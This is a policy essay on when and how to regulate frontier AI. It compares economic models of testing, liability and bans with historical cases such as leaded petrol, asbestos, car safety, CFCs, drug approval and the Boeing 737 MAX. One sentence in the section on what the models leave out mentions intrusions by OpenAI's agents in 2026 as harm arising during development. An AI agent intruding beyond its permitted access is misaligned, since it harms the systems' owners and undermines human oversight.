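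*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, centres its proposal on trials with a limited group of users. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must run such a trial. After the trial, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This second decision is a form of pre-release approval, but it rests on evidence from real use. The preprint cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks.

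They don't think developers can be relied on to test their systems whenever they should, since developers ignore some of the harm to others and may be too optimistic about it. They quote an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the only appropriate way to address the risks was "to ship product and learn". In their model, a tax on expected harm would not solve the problem, because the regulator cannot observe how dangerous a developer believes its system to be, and so cannot tell what tax would lead it to test. The regulator can require a test without knowing either.

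### When after-the-fact instruments do better

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares ways of dealing with a technology that use has shown to be harmful. There are two competing designs, A and B. Researchers choose which one to improve, and firms choose which to use. After the first period, suppose everyone knows that A is harmful, while B remains uncertain. Gans ranks four possible responses, from best to worst:

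1. Make those responsible pay for any harm that occurs.
2. Tax the use of A by the amount of its harm.
3. Ban the use of A.
4. Ban research on A.

A research ban ranks last because firms keep using the existing harmful version and no one is allowed to improve it. A ban on use prevents that harm, but it also rules out a better version that might be worth using. Suppose technology A yields 10 and does harm worth 15. Society is better off without it, but if another round of research would raise the yield to 20, the improved version would be worth using despite the harm. A tax allows for both cases, since firms will pay it only if the technology is worth more than the harm.

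Liability does better still because it also covers harm from B. Under the tax, a firm can avoid paying by switching to B, so it has no reason to consider that B may be harmful too. A firm that expects to pay for any future harm has to consider the risk of both designs.

The ranking holds under restrictive conditions. The harm must be moderate, so that a harmful design is worth using once researchers have improved it enough. Gans finds a stronger case for bans when the harm is larger. Firms must also be able to switch designs freely, which excludes the irreversibility that worries Acemoglu and Lensman. Finally, the regulator must be allowed to tax or ban only designs already known to be harmful. Without this restriction, a tax based on expected harm would produce the best outcome under Gans's assumptions about research.

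Gans's paper gives little support to the view that governments should wait before acting on a possible catastrophe. All four responses come after a first period of use, and Gans assumes that this first use is worth the risk. He doesn't compare liability with a rule that would have prevented the first use. He also limits damages to the value that the technology produces, counting the gains of both its developers and its users. Liability would work less well if a court could collect damages from only one of these groups.

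### What the models leave out

In all these models, harm comes from use by firms or the public, so none of their policies, even a long delay before release, would prevent harm during development, such as the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026. In the two-period example, waiting for a perfect test is worth at most 9. If development itself carried an expected loss of more than 9, it would be better not to build the technology, even with a perfect test afterwards. The 2023 letter called for a pause in training, and models of adoption cannot show whether that would have been right.

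Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, consider a single decision-maker whose choice binds everyone. But if a rival deploys the same technology anyway, a country that waits may lose the benefits and still suffer the harm. Gans mentions that countries can also learn from one another's experience. Each then has a reason to let others take the risk of going first, so all of them may learn too little.

The treatment of catastrophe is another weakness. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output and assume that society is indifferent to risk, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. They acknowledge that risk aversion could greatly change the trade-off between growth and disaster. If the harm is human extinction, nobody will be alive to use what was learned in the first period.

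### What a government can prepare before it knows

A government can prepare to regulate AI while postponing restrictions. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait until AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable before they start building the capacity to regulate, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Gans similarly recommends investing early in the means to limit harm, and funding alternative designs so that there is something to switch to. Nuclear power shows why alternatives matter. Light-water reactors came to dominate after developers chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer.

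The most valuable preparation depends on the size of the harm. When the government in the two-period example cannot withdraw the technology and the test catches only half of the harmful cases, its best choice is to deploy now, which is worth 8. A perfect test would raise this to 9, while the ability to withdraw the technology would raise it to 13. If a harmful technology does 300 in damage per period instead of 60, the best choice is not to use it, which is worth 0. The ability to withdraw it would then add nothing, because even one period of use is too dangerous, but a perfect test would add 9. Governments should therefore give priority to keeping deployment reversible when the potential harm is moderate, and to finding out more before anyone deploys when it is catastrophic.

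## How late regulation has worked for other technologies

The case for waiting depends on evidence of harm building up while people use a technology, and on governments acting on that evidence. Leaded petrol, asbestos, cars, ozone-depleting chemicals and social media all came into wide use before governments seriously restricted them, so they give some idea of how long this takes. Much of the history given here for leaded petrol and asbestos comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013.

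In the table, a warning counts if it came from someone with relevant evidence or expertise. A rule counts if it was binding, lasted, and applied to at least one whole country.

| Technology | First credible warning | First binding rule | Measured effect | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 (US) | 1972 (Germany), 1973 (US) | Average blood lead of American children fell from 13.7 to 2.0 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 2000 | About 824 million IQ points among Americans alive in 2015, from all sources of lead |
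| Asbestos | 1898 (UK) | 1931 (UK); bans in 1998–99 | Little from the 1931 rules, which inspectors hardly enforced | 250,000–400,000 deaths expected in the EU, on a 2001 estimate |
| Cars | 1930s (US) | 1968 (US) | Up to 613,501 American lives saved from 1960 to 2012, including by voluntary measures | No reliable total; 28,183 occupants died in 1960 alone |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978 (US, spray cans); 1987 treaty | Production and use down by nearly 99 per cent | Ozone over Antarctica not expected to recover until about 2066 |
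| Social media (harm to minors) | 2011 (US) | 2022–24 (EU, UK, Australia) | Not yet clear | Disputed |

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive that would stop fuel from igniting too early in its more powerful engines. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee recount what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. They are not neutral, since Herbert Needleman did some of the main research on lead and children's intelligence and the industry attacked him for it. But they quote at length from the original letters and hearings.

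In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised the matter with General Motors, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Two years later about a dozen workers who made the additive died. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

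The US Surgeon General had planned two or three days of discussion on leaded petrol, including on alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended in under seven hours without discussing the alternatives. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, answered that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster similarly makes one less likely. This inference fails if the harm is slow and nobody is measuring it.

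The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, which the Public Health Service never did. For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared men who handled it with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was normal and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the levels Kehoe considered normal were about 600 times higher than those of pre-industrial people.

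The history of leaded petrol complicates Gans's argument that people learn about some of AI's harms only through use. Millions of people breathed exhaust from leaded petrol for decades, but the world learned very little from it because nobody independent was collecting the evidence.

Germany limited the lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in December 1973. Manufacturers sued and at first won, but an appeal court restored the rule in 1976. Health was only part of the reason for the change. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had led General Motors to fit its cars with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company, which had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, now had good reason to want lead out of petrol.

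The results came quickly. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners halved the amount of lead they put in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Petrol doesn't account for the whole decline in blood lead over the following decades, because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans. But lead in the air fell almost exactly in line with lead in petrol.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how many IQ points Americans lost to childhood lead exposure. It takes children's blood lead levels from national surveys that began in 1976, uses petrol consumption to predict levels back to 1940, and applies existing estimates of the IQ points lost at each level. The estimated average loss was 2.6 points per American alive in 2015, and 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970. The figures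 for people born before 1976 use predicted blood lead levels. The total includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, and excludes everyone who had died by 2015. The same team has since used this approach to estimate lead's effect on mental health, according to Duke Today (2024).

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers. A British inquiry that year still left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, after a doctor testified that factories were now doing more to control dust. The same doctor had described a patient who said that nine men from his workroom had all died at about thirty. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the patient's claim or examined the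 workers still at the factory.

By 1918, American and Canadian insurers had recognized the risk of asbestos and were refusing to cover asbestos workers. This partly supports Trout's hope that insurers will notice risks before governments do. But insurers later forgot what they had learned, and pollution claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, nearly caused Lloyd's of London to collapse in the early 1990s.

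The British government finally commissioned a proper study of 363 workers, which in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them. Among those with at least twenty years in the job, the figure was 66 per cent. Rules on dust, medical checks and compensation followed in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although people who worked with the finished product were often in greater danger. In the early 1960s, the American doctor Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with long exposure and found asbestosis in 339.

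Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear, so every study described the effects of conditions that no longer existed. Manufacturers could reply that factories were cleaner now, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". An AI developer can make a similar reply when evidence of slow harm is about a model it has already replaced.

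Liability for asbestos came too late to make much difference. Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, was still paying some widows £1 a week under arrangements that had hardly changed since the 1930s. In 1994 it made provision for claims of up to £1 billion, almost thirty years after its annual profits peaked at about £9 million. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, was profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

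Britain, France and the EU adopted full bans on asbestos in the late 1990s. A Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned it in 1965, once experts widely accepted that it caused the cancer mesothelioma, instead of in 1993, the country would have avoided 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The study was for Greenpeace, which had an interest in a large number, but even its figures imply that 18,600 people would have become victims despite the earlier ban, mostly because of asbestos they had already inhaled.

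### Cars and recalls

The deaths from car crashes were obvious without decades of study. In the 1930s, the Detroit surgeon Claire Straith, who repaired the faces of crash victims, was already urging carmakers to pad their dashboards. But crashes were mostly blamed on drivers' mistakes, and the United States had no national safety standards for cars until Congress passed a law in 1966. Most of the first standards took effect in 1968.

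Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), written for the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Kahane took the actual deaths in each year and used studies of each technology, from seat belts to electronic stability control, to calculate how many more people would have died without any of them. A standard for new cars takes years to reach most of the cars on the road, and the estimated number of lives saved each year grew from 115 in 1960, when few people wore belts, to 27,621 in 2012, when 86 per cent did and most vehicles had many other safety features.

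This figure is an upper limit on what regulation achieved, because it includes technology that carmakers fitted voluntarily or before the law required it. Vehicle technology also explains only part of the improvement in road safety. Occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent over the period. In 2012, 21,696 occupants died. By Kahane's estimate, another 27,621 would have died without the technology, for a total of about 49,300. At the 1960 rate, the total would have been about 113,000. The death rate would therefore have fallen by more than half even without the technology, probably because of better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care.

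The number of deaths that earlier regulation could have prevented before 1968 is harder to estimate. If every car in 1960 had had the safety technology of 2012, and it had prevented the same share of deaths, it would have saved nearly 16,000 lives that year. A law in 1960 could have saved fewer, mainly through belts, padding and stronger doors, because airbags and stability control did not yet exist.

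NHTSA does not approve cars before manufacture, but it can order a recall (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of reporting the defect and offer a free repair. This is a fairly strong form of after-deployment regulation, since the regulator knows who made the car and the manufacturer can usually find out who owns it. Yet for recalls between 2018 and 2022, major manufacturers had repaired 62.1 per cent of recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). NHTSA had found 60 per cent for recalls between 2014 and 2018.

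The repair rate already excludes cars that owners have scrapped or exported, and NHTSA can't verify the manufacturers' numbers. Vehicle age and the wait for a repair both strongly affect the rate. Some very dangerous defects stay on the road for years. In July 2020, nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags were still in use, five years after NHTSA ordered their recall.

Software makes recalls easier. NHTSA officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that manufacturers can now fix a growing number of recalled cars with over-the-air updates. An AI company can correct a model on its own servers even more easily, but it may not know who has copies of an open-weight model.

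### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

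The treaty is the best-known success of late regulation, although it was early in one respect, because governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments started with a modest commitment to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they built in regular scientific reviews. As the evidence strengthened and substitutes improved, they tightened the commitment in 1990 and again in 1992 to a complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. This is close to Collingridge's recommendation to make decisions that are easy to revise.

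According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances that the treaty controls. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery takes this long because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century. The phase-out also created a new problem, because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to reduce those too.

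### Social media

The American Academy of Pediatrics warned in 2011 that social media could expose children to bullying and might contribute to depression. Ten years later, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. In 2023 the US Surgeon General said there was too little evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children.

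Binding rules on the design of the platforms are recent. American law has restricted the collection of data from children under 13 since 1998, but a 1996 law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the platforms' design, including features like endless scrolling. Dozens of American states brought similar cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to protect minors and bans advertising that targets them by profiling, and Britain passed its own law in 2023. Australia has gone further, and since December 2025 has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It is too early to learn much about the effect on adolescents' mental health, although the accounts that platforms have closed can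 already be counted.

There is no accepted estimate of the harm from social media. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, so a link between heavy use and depression does not show which causes the other. Researchers also have a control group problem like Kehoe's, because so few adolescents have had no exposure. Regulation of social media has been slow so far, but it is too early to say it has failed.

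### Why some late rules worked

Car crashes were the easiest harm to trace. The police recorded each death, and investigators could often see which part of the car had caused the injury. Nobody can detect a loss of five IQ points in any one child. Asbestos falls between the two. Lung cancer has many causes, but mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos exposure that researchers in South Africa could link 45 of 47 cases to asbestos by asking the victims' colleagues and families. Most experts accepted the connection within about five years of that study. But clear attribution did not bring quick regulation, and Britain took more than thirty years after that to ban asbestos.

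Having few producers made CFCs easier to regulate, because governments needed the cooperation of only a small number of chemical companies. But it made leaded petrol harder to replace. By the mid-1930s, Ethyl additive was in at least 70 per cent of American petrol, and its maker refused to supply dealers who used alcohol in their other fuels. Asbestos cartels also worked to hold back substitutes. In its conclusions, the European Environment Agency recommends fewer technological "monopolies" as one of several remedies, and gives asbestos and CFCs as examples.

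Whether the producers had something else to sell seems to have mattered more. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could profit from the replacements. It was also a major producer of the lead additive, and it resisted regulation of that product. Needleman recalled a DuPont representative telling him, after a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. A recollection of such a conversation is weak evidence, but it fits how the company behaved in both cases.

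Having a substitute available achieved little. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend of petrol and 30 per cent alcohol. He praised the fuel but thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s. Asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused, which workers, their families and health services bore. A rule or tax that raised its price would have given substitutes a better chance.

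The last condition is that the damage stops or heals when use stops. A seat belt protects its wearer on the first trip. Blood lead fell within a few years of the limits on petrol, although the harm to children's brains was mostly permanent and the lead is still in the soil. Mesothelioma deaths in Britain were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. When harm takes that long to end, the measured benefits of a late rule may go mostly to people born after the first warnings.

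### Why these cases may mislead

The European Environment Agency chose its cases because something had gone wrong. It asked specialists to find the earliest warnings of each hazard and analyse how governments used or ignored them, according to its *Environmental issue report 22/2001* (2001). Its later *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes the earlier volume as covering "a selection" of hazards. Choosing cases this way is sensible for studying why governments ignore warnings that turn out to be right, but it cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right.

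Suppose 100 new technologies each attract a credible warning and 10 of them prove seriously harmful. A government that acted on every warning would also restrict 90 harmless technologies, so the policy would be worthwhile only if the average harm it prevented was more than nine times the average harm done by a needless restriction. Nobody has a good estimate of either number for technology in general. Regulatory false alarms do occur, but fewer historians write about them. A book about only the 10 harmful technologies would leave out the needless restrictions and so suggest that governments should always act on warnings.

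The delays in the table also depend on when one starts counting. The first British asbestos rule took 33 years if counted from Deane's report, but one year if counted from the 1930 study. Needleman's study linking low levels of lead to children's intelligence appeared in 1979, six years after the American rule. Both governments acted fairly soon after they had strong evidence, or before they had it. Most of the delay came earlier, when a few people had warned of the danger but nobody with both money and independence was investigating it. These cases therefore support funding research early more than they support banning a technology at the first warning.

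Estimates of the harm from late regulation always depend on a model, because nobody can observe the same technology under earlier control. German researchers modelled what would have happened if Germany had never limited lead in petrol, and if it had begun in 1961 instead of 1972. Without limits, average blood lead would have risen well beyond the level that health officials considered potentially harmful. With limits from 1961, it would have stayed lower than it actually did. They also found that the German rules had cost the economy very little, although the industry had predicted large costs. But people had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and engineers had known since the 1920s of other ways to stop engines from knocking. An early limit could cost far more for a technology with unknown dangers and no obvious replacement, and that cost cannot be estimated from a model of leaded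 petrol.

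## How approval before sale has worked for other technologies

Regulators must approve new medicines, airliners and the riskiest medical devices before they reach the public, and in Europe they must also approve genetically modified crops. The history of these products gives some evidence of how much the public loses through caution when most products are useful, which the history of leaded petrol cannot show. It also shows how regulators have come to approve some dangerous products.

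### Two disasters and two drug laws

In 1937 an American company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse.

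Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, according to the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank. Most Americans escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. The economist Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the agency was using its powers under the 1938 law. But the drug had reached some American doctors for experimental use, which the government regulated only lightly.

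Congress dealt with that gap in 1962 by giving the FDA power over clinical trials. A company must submit its plan, and the agency can stop the trial or order changes. This is a form of development control, since it applies before the company has a product to sell. The same law removed the 180-day limit and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement came out of Senate hearings that began in 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed it without the alarm over thalidomide.

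### What the 1962 law cost

To measure the law's effect, Peltzman had to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that they develop more when the market grows and fewer when many drugs already exist:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of drugs introduced in a year that contain a chemical never sold before, *X* and *P* measure recent prescriptions and spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of such drugs already introduced. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the equation predicted an average of about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the 1960s, but the actual average was 16.

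Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman estimated what new drugs were worth to patients and checked the results against experts' ratings. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

An equation fitted to only 15 years of data is a fragile basis for this. The number of new drugs had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although Peltzman's equation accounts for nearly all of that decline. His comparison with Britain is stronger evidence. In 1960–61, 1.13 times as many new drugs went on sale in the United States as in Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. If scientists everywhere had been running out of ideas, the ratio should not have halved.

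The main reply is that the law also did some good. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, so his estimate doesn't include any disaster that the law prevented. The Cato Institute article goes much further and claims that the law, by keeping drugs off the market for six decades, has caused a greater tragedy than thalidomide. That claim depends on how many lives the missing drugs would have saved, which is much harder to estimate than how many drugs are missing.

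Drug approval also changed which companies could afford to innovate. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an earlier Cato Institute article. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation was a major reason for the higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms.

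Approval does not have to be slow. In 2020 regulators cleared COVID-19 vaccines within months of the first trials, after companies had tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that speeding up approval had unprecedented net benefits. The case was exceptional because governments paid for much of the work in advance and the disease was so common that trials gave quick results.

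### What approval misses

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26 per cent chance of including even one case, and one case would not prove that the drug had caused it. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will develop liver failure. Examiners would need far larger trials or evidence from ordinary use to detect the risk, however careful they were.

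A study published in *JAMA* in 2017 followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third needed significant safety action after approval, most commonly a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Only three left the market. The FDA therefore rarely approved a drug that should not have been on sale at all, but it often approved one without knowing about an important risk.

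Reviewing drugs faster may make this worse. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems after sale. The FDA can also grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit. Of 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed safety action and two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Dying patients may reasonably accept that risk. The *JAMA* count suggests that speed does not always cause these problems. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had more problems later, but those with the shortest reviews had fewer, perhaps because the evidence for them was clearer.

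The FDA now continues to examine drugs after approving them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 drugs the agency approved between 2009 and 2012 had to undergo at least one study after going on sale.

### Medical devices and the similarity route

The United States reviews medical devices in two main ways. The riskiest devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. Most others that need review go through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so a product can reach patients even though nobody has run a clinical trial on it or its predecessors.

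Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices had been cleared through the lighter route, and 21 had gone through full approval. The lighter route therefore lets through many products whose failure can seriously harm or kill people, which is a reason to doubt how well regulators sort devices. The count does not show that a cleared device is more likely to fail, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and fully approves only a few dozen. The devices that need full approval are also more dangerous to begin with.

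A clearer example is an artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company sold two versions abroad, but only one reached the American market, through the similarity route. The other needed full approval there. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must obtain a certificate that the design meets safety standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this certificate. A manufacturer that alters an existing model can apply for an amended certificate, which limits how much of the design it must prove again. Boeing obtained one in March 2017 for the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of a design the FAA first certified in 1967.

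The new model had larger engines, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The FAA relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of its checking. Congress mandated this system, as Good Morning America reported, and at Boeing it meant that some engineers represented the regulator while working for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what went wrong:

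- In 2016 one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data. He did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not pass this on to the FAA, and again no rule required it to.
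- In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives reported "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's own inspector general agreed on the central points in 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's structure did not give the representatives enough independence.

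Using only government inspectors would not have solved every problem. The House committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the simulator tests for the aircraft's return to service, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. Penalties were also small. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA accepted $1.21 million to settle two cases that involved pressure on the representatives. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 had been nearly $20 billion. A law passed in 2020 allows larger penalties.

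Monitoring after sale failed too. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash, and grounded it three days after the second, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Grounding the plane after the first crash would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. Flying is nevertheless extremely safe, and the watchdog describes the FAA's historical record as excellent, so the MAX is more useful for understanding how certification can fail than for estimating how often it does.

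### Genetically modified crops

In the European Union, genetic modification alone triggers a full review. A company needs authorisation for each crop, which involves a risk assessment by the European Food Safety Authority and a vote by member governments. Since 2015, a country has been able to ban the cultivation of a crop that the EU has authorised. American agencies focus more on the traits of the finished plant and apply older laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. Consulting the FDA about food safety is voluntary, but developers normally do it.

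More than 90 per cent of American maize and soya is genetically modified. European farmers grow only one type of modified maize commercially, mostly in Spain, though Europe imports large amounts of modified animal feed.

There is no accepted estimate of how much Europe has lost through this caution. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, while reducing pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers have probably given up less than these averages suggest. Farmers who adopt a new crop early may also be better at farming, which would make the crop's effect look larger than it is.

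The benefits of this caution are also hard to measure. The American National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that genetically modified foods on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones, but that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. In a passage quoted by the Nature Institute, the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume warns that weak risk assessment of these crops could repeat the mistakes made with asbestos. Asbestos was already injuring workers when inspectors first warned about it, whereas people have eaten modified crops for decades with no comparable sign of harm.

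### How often caution turns out to be needless

In the same 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviews 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then compared each case with the conclusions of scientific panels or, where there were none, with published research.

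They took their definition of a false alarm from an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case counted only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
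|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a product. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that then did little damage. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By that December it had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The saccharin case concerned a warning label.

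Only food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, involved approval before sale. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no further uses until the 1980s, although international reviews eventually found irradiated food safe. American estimates put the benefits of irradiation at 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs. But shoppers did not want irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, so earlier approval might have achieved little.

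Hansen and Tickner's numbers do not support their broad conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. If all 32 uncertain cases involved regulation and proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. They accept that sorting the cases is partly subjective, and published the full list so that others could check it. A bigger problem is that they started from a list of critics' complaints, which leaves out regulations that nobody complained about and needless ones that nobody noticed. Such a list can show how often the critics were wrong, but not how often precaution is.

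The definition also excludes the harm that Peltzman measured. A law that delays a hundred good drugs to stop a few bad ones responds to a real risk, so it would never count as a false alarm, however much harm the delays caused. And if a regulator keeps a harmless product off the market, nobody may ever collect the evidence that it was harmless.

### What approval needs, and what frontier AI has

Approval works best when the product stays the same afterwards. Each pill contains the same chemical as the ones in the trial, but a developer can change an AI model every few weeks, and the model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power it gets after training. A regulator could approve each version separately, but would then have to decide which changes were small enough to skip a full review. The similarity route for devices and the amended certificate for the 737 MAX both show that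 people can miss a dangerous difference when a product resembles an earlier one. A new version of an AI model may also look almost identical to users and still have a dangerous new ability.

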